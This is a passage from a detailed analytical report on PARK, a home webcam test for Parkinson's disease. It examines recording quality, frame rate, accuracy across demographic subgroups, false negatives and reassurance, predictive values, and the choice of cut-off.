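Human annotators rated the quality of the recordings in PARK's test sessions. PARK was right in 79.1% of the 106 sessions with three good recordings and in 80.5% of the 15 sessions with no good recordings. Islam and colleagues take this as evidence that PARK remains accurate when video quality is poor.

Fifteen sessions provide very little evidence. An accuracy of 80% means 12 correct answers out of 15, and the published margin of error is 19.5 points, so the true accuracy could be anywhere from 61% to 100%. A test that was right only 60% of the time would get at least 12 out of 15 about one time in eleven. The comparison also left out the worst recordings, because the automatic checks had already removed them.

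The sessions with one or two good recordings are more informative. If the annotators rated all 320 test sessions, there were 199 of these, and subtraction gives an accuracy of about 81% for them. That is about two percentage points higher than for sessions with three good recordings, with a margin of error of nine points. PARK therefore probably loses no more than about eight points of accuracy when one or two recordings are flawed, unless the two groups contained very different mixes of people.

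### NeuroSift's check of home recordings

Another project from the Rochester group shows how often home recordings go wrong. *NeuroSift for Task-Aware Quality Assurance of Multimedia Data* (Sooyong Park, 2026) describes software that rates the quality of recordings before a model analyses them. The project used 2,516 recordings of tapping, smiling and speech from the PARK website, most of them made at home without supervision.

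Two doctoral students and an undergraduate rated recordings as poor, borderline or good. Before they had written rules, all three gave the same rating to only 48% of the tapping videos. They then agreed on a points system in which a tapping video loses one point if the wrist is only partly visible and two if it is out of view for more than two seconds. One lost point makes a recording borderline, and two make it poor. With these rules, all three agreed on 90% of a new set of tapping videos, 68% of smiles and 88% of speech recordings.

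Park's team then trained a model for each task to predict the rating from measurements such as the number of taps, the brightness of the face and background noise. The lower half of the table shows the models' results on recordings from people not in the training data.

| | Tapping | Smile | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 921 | 898 | 697 |
| Rated poor | 31% | 23% | 10% |
| Rated borderline | 18% | 22% | 10% |
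| Rated good | 51% | 55% | 81% |
| Recordings in the test | 121 | 100 | 100 |
| Model gave the same rating | 70% | 59% | 82% |
| Always answering "good" | 45% | 52% | 76% |
| Poor recordings the model rated poor | 77% | 50% | 91% |

If the quality of a user's recordings were independent across tasks, about half of all users would submit at least one poor recording. The true share is probably lower, because someone with bad lighting is likely to have it in every video. The model was clearly useful for tapping, but for smiles it was only seven points better than rating every recording good, and it rated half of the poor ones too highly.

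Some of the rules penalise possible signs of PD. A tapping video counts as poor if it lasts 20 seconds or more, or if the person pauses for more than five seconds, and severe bradykinesia can cause both. Park notes that reduced facial expression can also look like an incomplete smile. The models' error rates did not differ significantly between people with and without PD, but this offers little reassurance because an error here means disagreement with the annotators, who followed the same rules.

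The study did not test whether NeuroSift makes PARK more accurate. The benefit could be small, because PARK was about as accurate with one or two flawed recordings as with none. A strict filter might then mainly leave more people without a result. Park proposes testing this by comparing no filter, a lenient filter and a strict one, and counting how many people each leaves without a prediction.

### Frame rate

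Video does not capture movement that happens between frames. In their 2023 tapping study, Islam and colleagues used recordings that averaged 30 frames a second. For the 2026 validation, they converted every video to 15 frames a second, or one frame every 67 milliseconds. At that rate, a video of someone tapping five times a second has three frames per tap.

Three frames are enough to count the taps, because a recording can capture any regular rhythm slower than half its frame rate, here 7.5 taps a second. They are not enough to measure each tap well. The fingers are at their widest only for an instant, and the nearest frame can be 33 milliseconds away. If the angle between the fingers rises and falls smoothly between 0° and 50°, and n is the number of frames per tap, the lowest possible reading of the peak is

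50° × (1 + cos(180°/n)) / 2

The table applies this to a very fast tapper and to two patients whose average tap times Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues published in March 2026. The patient who averaged 0.34 seconds per tap scored 0 for tapping on the MDS-UPDRS, and the one who averaged 0.42 seconds scored 3.

| Time per tap | Frames per tap at 15 a second | Lowest reading of 50° | Frames per tap at 30 a second | Lowest reading of 50° |
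|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 s | 3.0 | 38° | 6.0 | 47° |
| 0.34 s | 5.1 | 45° | 10.2 | 49° |
| 0.42 s | 6.3 | 47° | 12.6 | 49° |

The error varies from tap to tap because the frames catch each movement at a different point. An error of up to 5° could hide a real decrement of a few degrees per tap, or make steady taps seem to shrink. Timing is also affected. If every tap lasts 0.34 seconds, or 5.1 frames, software that counts whole frames would usually record five and occasionally six, making a steady rhythm look slightly uneven.

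Errors are largest for people who tap fast, many of whom are healthy, so a low frame rate tends to make healthy people look a little more like patients. PARK can partly compensate because its training videos had the same frame rate, but training cannot restore the missing detail.

It is less clear whether this matters in practice. Islam and colleagues also sampled 15 frames a second in their February 2026 benchmark of video foundation models, which might help explain the poor results for finger tapping. But turning the palm, another quick repeated movement, gave the best results at the same frame rate, so frame rate cannot be the whole explanation.

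Higher frame rates do not always help. *Quantifying Similarities Between MediaPipe and a Known Standard* tested how accurately MediaPipe, the program PARK uses to track hands, tracks arm movements. Tracking at 30 frames a second was about as accurate as in the main analysis, but tracking at 120 was less accurate, possibly because of how the researchers processed the extra frames. The review *Video-Based Data-Driven Models for Diagnosing Movement Disorders* found only two PD studies that used at least 120 frames a second. One measured tremor frequency to within 0.174 cycles a second, and the other reached 77% accuracy with 15-second clips. Neither shows how well ordinary video would have done, and the review found no direct comparisons with other types of recording.

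The user's computer can also affect accuracy. *Verification of Criterion-Related Validity for Developing a Markerless Hand Tracking Device* notes that MediaPipe's performance depends heavily on the camera's frame rate and the machine that runs it. The machine matters mainly for live tracking. PARK analyses the video after recording it, so a slow computer should not affect the tracking unless it drops frames while recording.

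### Resolution and compression

Video calls combine several of these problems. In *Video-Based Hand Pose Estimation for Remote Assessment of Bradykinesia in Parkinson's Disease*, Acevedo Trebbau, Bandini and Guarin (2023) filmed the same finger taps with two cameras at once. One saved high-quality video directly. The other sent its picture through a Zoom call, which the researchers recorded at 25 frames a second and 640 by 360 pixels. One person then marked the fingertips by hand in every frame to provide the correct positions.

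In ten healthy people, MediaPipe's measurements explained 98% of the variation in finger distance in the direct recordings and 90% in the Zoom recordings. It was the best of seven tracking models, and the next best fell from 97% to 73%. Over Zoom, tracking got worse as people tapped faster, because quick movements blurred the fingers.

The drop from 98% to 90% had a large effect on the measurements that matter for PD. Acevedo Trebbau and colleagues repeated the comparison with six patients and calculated ten features of their tapping, including amplitude, speed and decrement. In the direct recordings, agreement with the hand-marked values was excellent for most features (ICC above 0.90). Over Zoom, it was poor or moderate for most of them, with ICCs from 0 to 0.71. Only frequency and timing still agreed well, but the researchers had marked the start and end of each tap by hand, so the software's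 ability to time taps over Zoom remains untested.

PARK avoids the worst of this because its website uploads a finished recording instead of relying on a live connection. However, its converted videos are closer to the Zoom recordings than to the direct ones, with slightly more pixels (640 by 480) and fewer frames per second. The experiment cannot separate the effects of resolution, frame rate and compression, because all three changed together. With 16 participants, it also gives only a rough estimate of their combined effect.

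Blurred video also causes problems for doctors. According to the review *Neurological Examination via Telemedicine*, raters' video scores match their own in-person scores less closely for bradykinesia and tremor than for walking and balance. In one study, a rater had to ask a patient to tap more slowly because the picture was blurred, even though the test measures speed.

### Lighting, camera angle and phones

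Many researchers avoid the problems of home recording by filming in a clinic. In *Computer Vision Analysis for Objective Motor Assessment in Parkinson's Disease*, participants sat in an armchair in front of a white background and a fixed camera, and the researchers excluded any segment in which more than 5% of frames were dropped or blurred. Results from such a setup are weak evidence of accuracy in a dim kitchen. Even in a clinic, recordings can fail. In their earlier analysis of 508 videos from 74 patients, Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues discarded 19 because the patient's hands were partly out of the picture.

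The camera angle matters because a single camera captures only movement across its line of sight. If the hand turns 30° away from the camera, the gap between the fingertips looks about 13% smaller, and at 60° it looks half as wide. A constant angle shrinks every tap by the same proportion, so a decrement would still be visible. A hand that gradually turns away during the test is a bigger problem, because its taps seem to shrink even if they do not.

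The wrist angle that PARK measures is especially unreliable when the camera faces the hand from the front. Zarrat Ehsan and colleagues got better results by measuring the distance between the fingertips instead, but all their videos, including the 4,073 in their expanded dataset, came from clinic visits. Measuring fingertip distance could help more at home, where users choose their own camera position.

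Phone cameras are good enough for this kind of test. Acevedo Trebbau and colleagues made their direct recordings of patients with an iPhone 12 on a tripod. *Screening for Parkinson's disease using "computer vision"* describes a screening test that uses smartphone video of both hands to measure how fast and regular the taps are and how much they shrink.

PARK's results may not carry over to phones, because its users are told to use a computer. NeuroSift rates any smile video recorded on a phone or tablet as poor, however clear the picture is, so some of the "poor" recordings in that study may have been usable. The rule would be a serious obstacle in places where many people have a phone but no computer, and these places often have the fewest neurologists.

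### Women and non-white users

Islam and colleagues combined PARK's three test groups to compare accuracy by sex, race and age. The table's figures for women and non-white users are theirs. The others are calculated from their margins of error and the total of 257 correct answers in 320 sessions.

| | Accuracy | Approximate number of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 77.8% ± 6.7 | 148 |
| Everyone else | 83% | 172 |
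| Non-white users | 76.3% ± 11.3 | 54 |
| Everyone else | 81% | 266 |

The researchers found no significant difference by sex (p = 0.245), race (p = 0.293) or age (p = 0.206). In the abstract, they conclude that performance "remains stable across sex, age, and ethnicity", and later they refer to PARK's "readiness for equitable, real-world use". They are more cautious in their limitations, where they say that many subgroups were small and that some findings may reflect a lack of statistical power.

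Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. To compare two accuracies, p₁ and p₂, at the usual significance level of 5%, the number of sessions needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. Small differences require far more data to detect because the difference is squared in the denominator.

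| True accuracies | Sessions needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 81% and 76% | About 1,050 |
| 81% and 71% | About 280 |
| 81% and 61% | About 80 |

PARK's test had about 54 sessions from non-white users. If the true accuracies were 81% and 76%, a study of this size would have had only about a one-in-eight chance of finding a significant difference. It could reliably detect only gaps of around 20 percentage points or more. Some participants contributed several sessions, which further reduces the amount of information in the data.

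Observed accuracy was about five points lower for non-white users than for everyone else, with a 95% confidence interval from 17 points lower to 7 points higher. The data are therefore compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a test that is right only about two-thirds of the time for non-white users.

Researchers would need a non-inferiority study to show that PARK is about equally accurate for both groups. If it were 80% accurate for each, they would need about 1,000 sessions per group to rule out a shortfall of more than five percentage points.

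Even if accuracy were equal across groups, the rate of missed cases could differ. In the main test of their smile model, Adnan and colleagues found an error rate of 8.4% for non-white participants and 13.1% for white participants. But only seven of the 119 non-white participants had PD, so the 8.4% is almost entirely a measure of false alarms. The model identified all seven, compared with 79% of the 70 white participants with PD. With only seven cases, a true miss rate of 40% among non-white people with PD would still be plausible.

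Non-white participants in the PARK studies rated the tool higher than white participants did for usability, usefulness and benefits, and more strongly preferred it to a clinic visit. Islam and colleagues suggest that poorer access to neurologists may explain this. If so, the people most likely to rely on PARK are among those for whom its accuracy is least certain.

### Older people

Adnan and colleagues found that the smile model made more errors as age increased, with a correlation of 0.35 (p = 0.004). A correlation this strong across all 827 participants would have a much smaller p-value. The published value fits about 65 data points, so they probably used the average error rate at each year of age. The result is good evidence of a trend, but it does not show how much worse the model is for someone aged 75 than for someone aged 55.

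The researchers suspect that the model recognised many healthy participants partly by their youth. This advantage disappears among older people, who are most likely to need the test, so an accuracy figure for participants over 60 would be more useful than one for all adults. The correlation between age and errors was not significant in the two external groups, but these had only 75 and 149 people.

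### Results from Bangladesh

Of PARK's 1,865 participants, 1,751 (93.9%) lived in the United States. The other 114 lived in 35 other countries or did not report where they lived. Both external tests also took place in the United States. The published results therefore do not show how well the current version of PARK works elsewhere.

The best evidence from another country comes from testing the smile model in Bangladesh, where it misclassified 20 of the 103 men (19.4%) and two of the 46 women (4.3%). Adnan and colleagues suggest that people in Bangladesh may smile differently, and point out that 91.2% of the people in the training data lived in the United States.

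Different ways of smiling could explain why a model does worse in Bangladesh, but not by themselves why it does worse there only for men. In the US clinic, the model was instead wrong more often for women (25.0%) than for men (16.3%), although that difference was not significant. The gap in Bangladesh was one of 15 subgroup comparisons in the paper. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about one in five.

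The gap could also reflect differences between the men and women who took part. Only 14 people in the Bangladesh group had PD, and the model made more errors on people with PD than on people without it. If most of the 14 were men, or if the men were older than the women, the men's error rate would be higher even if the model were equally accurate for men and women of the same age and diagnosis. A larger study with men and women of similar ages would be needed to separate these explanations.

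### Skin tone and language

PARK relies on other organisations' tracking programs to analyse faces and hands. According to Acevedo Trebbau and colleagues, Google trained MediaPipe's hand model on about 30,000 real and artificial images from a private dataset, so outsiders cannot check how well it represents different skin tones. If the model is worse at tracking a dark hand against a dark background, the user might receive no result or a distorted one.

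The PARK studies cannot rule this out. Islam and colleagues report accuracy by race, a crude substitute for skin tone, and group all non-white users together. In the February 2026 benchmark, only 77 of the 1,888 participants identified as Black and 68 as Asian, while 350 did not give their race. NeuroSift's error rate for tapping videos did not differ significantly between white and non-white users, but its test set had only 121 recordings. A direct test would measure tracking errors in people with different skin tones under the same lighting.

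Language is a more obvious problem because PARK's speech task requires users to read an English sentence aloud. Someone who rarely speaks English may read slowly, pause or stress words differently. PD can also change the rhythm and clarity of speech, and a model trained mostly on Americans could confuse its effects with those of unfamiliarity with English. Speech has a large influence on PARK's score, so such an error could change the result. The 2026 validation does not report accuracy separately for people whose first language is not English.

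NeuroSift shows how such a problem can arise before a model is used to detect PD. The software checks whether someone has read the right sentence by transcribing the recording with standard speech recognition and comparing the text with the original. Its error rate for speech was significantly higher for non-white users, both when it sorted recordings into three ratings and when it only separated good recordings from all others. Park gives accent, dialect, microphone quality and background noise as possible reasons, and notes that racial disparities in speech recognition are well documented.

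A clear recording could therefore fail the check because the transcription software misheard the speaker. Park recommends that developers not treat an accent, a dialect or a speech impairment as evidence of a bad recording, and suggests human review or an alternative task for doubtful cases.

Translating the sentence would not be enough, because languages differ in their sounds and rhythm. The model would need new training data, or at least a new test, for each language. In Kabir and Munira's study of general-purpose models, the same language model did well with Bengali speakers but little better than guessing with speakers of three other languages. The recordings came from different datasets, so language may not be the only cause of the difference, but developers cannot assume that accuracy in one language will carry over to another.

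## What happens when the test wrongly reassures someone?

PARK gave a negative result in five of the 30 sessions that people with PD recorded at home. These people already had a diagnosis, so the mistake was unlikely to mislead them. Someone who does not know they have PD could put off seeing a doctor because of the same result. This risk is greatest for people with symptoms, because a larger share of them have PD and so a larger share of their negative results are wrong.

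### Missed cases and false alarms

Across the three test groups, PARK missed PD in 25 sessions and raised a false alarm in 38. Two doctoral students with three to five years' experience with PD videos looked for possible causes in all 63 sessions, and a session could have more than one.

| What the students noted | 25 missed sessions | 38 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No visible signs of PD in at least one task | 19 (76%) | – |
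| No visible signs in any task | 6 (24%) | – |
| Signs resembling PD in at least one task | – | 23 (61%) |
| Poor recording in at least one task | 10 (40%) | 20 (53%) |
| Poor recordings in all three tasks | 2 (8%) | 7 (18%) |
| User did not follow the instructions | Not reported | 22 (58%) |

In six of the missed sessions, the students saw no signs, so a neurologist with only the videos might have missed the disease too. Medication may have suppressed the signs, or the disease may mainly have affected something PARK does not record, such as walking, so better cameras would not have prevented these misses.

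In the other 19, at least one recording may have contained signs that PARK missed or that the other recordings outweighed. UFNet combines three tasks, so two that look normal can outweigh one that does not. PARK's final answer was right in 11 of the 24 sessions where only the speech network was right, and in eight of the 17 where only the tapping network was right. These sessions include people without PD, but they suggest that someone whose disease shows in a single task has only about an even chance of a correct result.

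The false alarms look easier to prevent. More than half involved a poor recording, and more than half involved a user who had not followed the instructions, most often those for tapping. A prompt to record again could fix both problems. Islam and colleagues also suspect that some users imitated PD to test the system.

However, the students reviewed only PARK's mistakes, and PARK was about as accurate with flawed recordings as with good ones. Asking users to record again may therefore prevent fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

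### How often a negative result is wrong

Suppose 10,000 members of the public take PARK at home and 1% of them have PD. With the sensitivity (83.3%) and specificity (78.4%) from the home test, PARK would find 83 of the 100 people with PD and miss 17. It would also flag about 2,140 of the 9,900 people without PD, so fewer than 4% of positive results would be right. Of the negative results, 99.8% would be right, but that is only slightly higher than the 99% of all those tested who do not have PD.

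Suppose 1,000 people take the test because they have noticed a tremor or slowness, and 20% of them have PD. PARK would detect the disease in 167 of the 200 people who have it and miss 33. It would give correct negative results to 627 of the 800 people without PD, so 33 of its 660 negative results, or one in 20, would be wrong.

| Share with PD | Positive results that are right (PPV) | Negative results that are right (NPV) | Wrong negative results |
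|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 99.8% | 1 in 460 |
| 5% | 17% | 98.9% | 1 in 90 |
| 20% | 49% | 94.9% | 1 in 20 |
| 45% (PARK's home test) | 76% | 85% | 1 in 7 |

The pattern follows from a simple rule. Odds are the chance of having PD divided by the chance of not having it, and a negative result multiplies them by a fixed factor:

odds after = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity = odds before × 0.21

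A negative result lowers a 20% chance of PD to about 5% (the odds fall from 0.25 to 0.053) and a 1% chance to 0.2%. Reassurance is therefore least safe for the people with the most reason to take the test. A 70-year-old whose hand has begun to shake may still have a substantial risk after a negative result, while a healthy 50-year-old learns little from one because their risk was already low.

The share of negative results that are wrong could also be higher than one in 20. If the true sensitivity at home were 70%, the low end of its margin of error, about one negative result in 11 would be wrong. People with undiagnosed PD may have milder signs than PARK's participants. Even a correct negative result can mislead someone whose symptoms come from another serious illness, because PARK tests only for PD.

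Islam and colleagues nevertheless suggest using PARK in roughly this situation, to help decide how urgently a patient with possible signs of PD, such as tremor, needs to be seen. A negative result could then move a patient with PD down the waiting list. Tremor is also an awkward example because none of PARK's three tasks involves filming the hands at rest, when PD tremor is most visible.

The smile model's positive results were less reliable in Bangladesh, where a smaller share of participants had PD. Adnan and colleagues found a PPV of 73.3% in cross-validation, where about 23% of participants had PD, but 35.6% in Bangladesh, where 9.4% did. Nearly two in three positive results in Bangladesh were therefore wrong. The lower share of PD alone would have reduced the PPV to about 48%, and the model's lower accuracy there explains the rest of the drop. The NPV in Bangladesh was 96.8%, although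 the model missed about four of the 14 people with PD. In a population where 1% had the disease, the same model would have a PPV of about 5%.

### Does a negative result delay care?

The PARK studies collected users' opinions of the test but did not measure whether a negative result affected when people saw a doctor. The evidence on that question is indirect and comes mostly from cancer research.

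Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018), in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal*, interviewed 26 people in Scotland and England who had bowel cancer despite a recent negative screening test. Participants had taken the result as an "all clear". Many did not think of the result when symptoms appeared, because they blamed piles, tiredness or age rather than cancer. Some who did suspect cancer said the result had led them to play down their symptoms and delay seeking help, though they usually had other reasons too, such as a holiday or a sick spouse. A few had taken the test partly because they already had symptoms, as many PARK users probably would.

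Interviews like these show how false reassurance happens but not how often. All the participants had cancer and were explaining their decisions afterwards. Only half of the people invited took part. In the focus groups described in *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, people expected a negative result to delay them in seeking help only briefly, if at all. They thought they would monitor new symptoms for a while and see a doctor if the symptoms persisted.

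In *Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?*, Cooper, Harvie and French (2017) reviewed nine studies that compared people who had received negative results with people who had not been screened. They found mostly small differences and concluded that false reassurance "should not be considered a significant harm of screening". But the studies measured worry, perceived risk, self-rated health and habits such as smoking, not how long people with symptoms took to see a doctor, so the conclusion is broader than the evidence. In *False-negative results in screening programmes*, Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues found that even good programmes miss cases, and that these misses may delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer.

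Normal results may also reassure people less than doctors expect. *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients* (Petrie and Sherriff, 2013) discusses a meta-analysis of tests in people unlikely to have a serious disease. The result, summed up in the title, suggests that many worried people would still seek help after a negative PARK result, and that a normal examination might not end the worry caused by a false alarm.

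The evidence of delay is stronger for people who already have symptoms. *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a 'false alarm'* (Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle, 2015) reviewed 19 studies of people who had gone to a doctor with possible cancer symptoms and received an all-clear. Many later assumed that new or returning symptoms came from the same harmless condition, sometimes years afterwards. Others stayed away because the doctor had dismissed them and they feared looking like hypochondriacs. In one study of 242 people with bowel cancer, diagnosis took 10.2 months for those first told they had a harmless condition and 2.4 months for the others.

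That gap overstates the effect of reassurance, because a wrong first diagnosis delays the right one even if the patient returns promptly, and cancers that doctors misjudge at first may be harder to recognise. Most of the 19 studies were also small and relied on interviews after the event. Still, their setting is closer to that of a PARK user with symptoms than routine screening is.

Skin-cancer apps offer a closer technical comparison, because people use them at home and software judges the image. *Algorithm based smartphone apps to assess risk of skin cancer in adults* (Freeman, Dinnes and colleagues, 2020) reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 78% for SkinVision, one of the apps reviewed. These figures are close to PARK's. The reviewers concluded that no such app could be relied on to detect all skin cancers, and warned that false reassurance could delay medical care.

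A later study, *An artificial intelligence based app for skin cancer detection* (Smak Gregoor, Sangers and colleagues, 2023), compared the insurance claims of 18,960 Dutch SkinVision users with those of 56,880 similar people who had not used the app. The table shows the users who received only low-risk results.

| Claims within a year | Low-risk users (11,919) | Matched non-users (35,757) |
|---|---|---|
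| Skin cancer | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Precancerous skin conditions | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Moles and benign tumours | 3.5% | 1.7% |

These users had about as many cancer claims as the non-users, and twice as many claims for harmless growths. If low-risk results had kept many people away from doctors, the users should have had fewer cancer claims. But people who photograph a suspicious spot probably have more skin cancer than average, so some cases could have been missed even though the two groups had similar numbers of claims. The researchers also had no data on how advanced the cancers were, and a delay of a few months might not show up in a year of claims.

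Dermatologists reviewed the Dutch app's images and changed 1,277 of the software's 45,990 low-risk ratings (2.8%) to high risk. PARK lacks this safeguard, so its users would get their result from software alone.

People seem to adjust their plans after online medical advice. *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker* cites a study of 158,000 consultations with Buoy, an app that asks about symptoms and recommends a level of care. Afterwards, 32% of users planned to seek less urgent care than before, and 4% planned to seek more urgent care. For Ada, a similar app, the figures were 12.8% and 1.2%. These figures measure users' intentions, and nobody checked whether the advice was right, so some users may have dropped an unnecessary visit.

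In the trial reported in *Determinants of Laypersons’ Trust in Medical Decision Aids*, 384 of 494 participants (77.7%) followed a decision aid's advice. The paper cites other studies in which patients mostly kept to their own judgement, and suggests that people may be more willing to accept advice before they reach a clinic, which is when someone would use PARK.

The most likely effect of a false negative result is a delayed diagnosis for some people with symptoms. Nobody can yet estimate how many people would be affected or how long the delays would last. Such delays may be more likely with PD than with many cancers, because its early signs develop slowly and are easy to blame on age. But the signs do not go away, so most people will eventually have a new reason to see a doctor.

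### What a delay costs

People with PD often wait a long time before they see a doctor. Lolekha and Jieamanukulkit (2025), in *Diagnostic Delays in Parkinson's Disease in Thailand*, examined the records of 109 newly diagnosed patients at a university hospital. The median time from first symptoms to first visit was 360 days, while the median from that visit to diagnosis was only ten days. A Mexican study cited in *Parkinson's disease*, the review of diagnosis in primary care, found an average of 39.3 months from symptoms to diagnosis. Some patients had hoped the symptoms would pass, felt ashamed or had trouble reaching a specialist, and some family doctors had given the wrong diagnosis.

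For someone with early Parkinson's disease, a positive home test could lead to a doctor's visit months sooner, but a negative result could delay that visit by confirming their hope that nothing is wrong.

The harm from a delayed diagnosis depends on what treatment can do. *An early diagnosis is not the same as a timely diagnosis* noted in 2018 that no treatment had been shown to change the course of PD. In 2025, *Predictive modeling to uncover Parkinson’s disease characteristics that delay diagnosis* described such treatments as still in trials. Levodopa relieves symptoms but has not been shown to slow the loss of nerve cells. Without a drug that does, a six-month delay mainly means six more months of untreated, unexplained slowness and stiffness. This harms the patient, but usually less than missing the chance to remove a cancer before it spreads.

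A missed diagnosis harms some people more than others. Someone who struggles to button a shirt or keeps losing their balance could benefit from treatment right away. Someone with a barely noticeable tremor may not need medication yet, and may or may not want to know. People whose PD is missed also cannot join trials for early PD. If a treatment in one of those trials proved able to slow the disease, every month of delay could mean losing nerve cells that no later treatment would restore, and PARK's current miss rate would be much harder to accept.

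A false alarm causes worry and takes up the person's time and a specialist's appointment. In *The impact of cancer expectations on psychological responses*, Marlow, Schmeising-Barnes and Waller (2025) interviewed 41 people who had tested positive on a blood test for many kinds of cancer, 21 of whom turned out not to have cancer. People's reactions depended heavily on whether their health and symptoms had led them to expect cancer. The uncertainty could last longer for PD, because no routine test is definitive and a neurologist may need to see the patient again before ruling the disease out.

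The number of false alarms matters as much as the distress each one causes. In NHS-Galleri, a large English trial of the blood test, about one person in 100 had a positive result, and about half of those had cancer. In the example where 1% of people have PD, PARK would flag 22 people in 100, and only one in 27 of those flagged would have the disease. The trade-off for the blood test's few false alarms is that it detected only about a third of cancers.

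For one person, several months of undiagnosed PD is probably worse than several weeks of needless worry. But in the general population, PARK would produce about 126 false alarms for every miss. If everyone who got a false alarm asked for an appointment, patients who already have symptoms would wait longer. In the group where 20% have PD, there would be only about five false alarms per miss, and people in that group have a reason to see a doctor anyway.

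### Uncertain results

Withholding uncertain results could reduce false reassurance, because PARK missed PD more often when its predictions were less certain. Sensitivity was 94.9% in the group with the lowest uncertainty. The published margins of error imply that this group contained about 115 of the 175 sessions from people with PD, and that PARK missed about six of them. That leaves about 19 misses among the other roughly 60 sessions, a sensitivity of about two-thirds.

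The current rule probably catches few of these cases, because it withholds very few results. About 40% of the 2026 sessions fell outside the lowest-uncertainty group. Withholding the results of all those sessions would prevent most of the misses but leave many more people without an answer. Islam and colleagues suggest instead that a doctor review uncertain cases or that the user repeat the test. Repeating it immediately would add little if the recording contains no signs of PD, and a second negative result could make the user more confident without good reason.

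Scores near the 0.5 cut-off, where PARK's calibration is weakest, need particular care. None of the predictions between 0.3 and 0.4 had low uncertainty, and 58% were in the two most uncertain groups. A user with a score of 0.38 would still be classified as negative.

A score that is well calibrated in PARK's test sessions, where the prevalence of PD was 55%, can mislead in groups where PD is rarer. The table shows roughly what the same scores would mean in two such groups, assuming that the scores were well calibrated in the test sessions and that only the share of people with PD changes.

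| PARK score | Chance of PD if 1% have it | Chance of PD if 20% have it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 0.5% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 45% |

Islam and colleagues consider it a safeguard that PARK gives a risk score instead of a yes or no. But a user without symptoms who reads 0.8 as an 80% chance of PD would be badly misled. Developers could reduce this problem by adjusting the score for the user's age and symptoms, but they would have to test the adjusted version.

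### Moving the cut-off

The table shows how moving the cut-off would change the estimated number of missed cases and false alarms. The estimates again assume bell curves of equal width, this time fitted to the home results.

| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | 10,000 people, 1% with PD | 1,000 people, 20% with PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 95% | 54% | 5 missed, 4,520 false alarms | 10 missed, 366 false alarms |
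| As tested | 83% | 78% | 17 missed, 2,140 false alarms | 33 missed, 173 false alarms |
| Higher | 54% | 95% | 46 missed, 495 false alarms | 91 missed, 40 false alarms |

In the general population, the lower cut-off would find 12 more people with PD, with about 200 extra false alarms for each. Among people with symptoms, it would find 23 more, with about eight extra false alarms for each, and about one negative result in 44 would be wrong instead of one in 20. A low cut-off therefore makes sense for people with symptoms and a high one for everyone else, so a public website with a single cut-off cannot suit both groups. Whether people have symptoms is a better guide to choosing the cut-off than how many neurologists their region has.

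### Wording, the chatbot and the surveys

A negative result should come with advice on what to do if people have symptoms now or develop them later. Patients in *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms* often lacked this advice. At the time of Freeman and colleagues' review, SkinVision's low-risk message was "Not much to worry about", with advice to watch for changes. For PARK, a safer message would be that the recordings showed no clear signs of PD, that the test misses about one in six people with PD, and that anyone with a tremor, slowness or stiffness should see a doctor whatever the score.

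Even well-worded advice may not prompt people with symptoms to see a doctor. The bowel-screening letters in Barnett and colleagues' study included this advice, but some participants remembered it only when they looked back. Advice based on the user's own answers might work better. SkinVision recorded "low risk with symptoms" as a separate category, which covered 13% of assessments in the Dutch study. If PARK asked about symptoms first, it could advise people who have them to see a doctor without giving them a reassuring score.

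Another option is to report only positive results, as the English cancer trial did. An earlier version of NHS-Galleri's *Who received a Galleri® test* gave the risk of false reassurance as one reason. The version updated in May 2026, *Who received a blood test?*, explains that a negative result does not rule out cancer. Participants who heard nothing could infer little from it, because the trial tested only half of their blood samples and did not reveal whose. PARK's users know they have taken the test, so they would assume that hearing nothing meant a negative result.

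PARK's chatbot can also direct users to neurologists and support groups. Islam and colleagues built it on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that much more capable models have since replaced. They instructed it not to discuss medication or treatment plans, not to interpret symptoms as a diagnosis, and to repeat that PARK is a screening tool and that users should make health decisions with a clinician. This advice is sensible, but users see it only if they open the chatbot. They were lukewarm about using it, rating their willingness at 2.05 out of 3 on average.

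The surveys were favourable overall. On the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, PARK averaged 70.8 in the supervised study and 75.5 at home. Home users rated their preference for PARK over a clinic appointment at 3.6 out of 5 on average, with convenience (4.21) and accessibility (4.14) rated highest and comfort (2.91) lowest. This preference is good for uptake, but it could also lead people to treat a negative result as a substitute for a visit. In written comments, most participants wanted a clinician to confirm the result. One control participant said they would not want to wait a month to see a doctor about a problem.

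Home users rated the risk at 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Islam and colleagues describe as low. The questions, such as whether PARK had caused anxiety or given potentially harmful responses, had yes-or-no answers, so an average of 0.28 means that more than a quarter of the answers reported a risk. Participants with PD reported more risk than those without it. They may have been thinking of the experience of learning they have the disease, which can affect quality of life for years, according to *Patient experiences of receiving a diagnosis of Parkinson’s disease*. One of them thought a medical professional should give the news.

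These ratings provide little evidence about false reassurance, because the participants with PD already knew they had it and the others reported no movement disorder. A more useful study would recruit people with new symptoms, randomly show half of them their PARK result, and compare how long each group took to see a doctor and receive a diagnosis.

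## What is lost when nobody examines the patient in person?

A webcam test such as PARK records how someone taps, smiles and speaks. In a clinic, a neurologist also moves the patient's limbs, tests their balance, asks which drugs they take and later checks whether treatment works. Without the physical examination, a doctor can still follow a known case of PD fairly well, but it is much harder to tell PD apart from the diseases that resemble it.

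### Rigidity and balance

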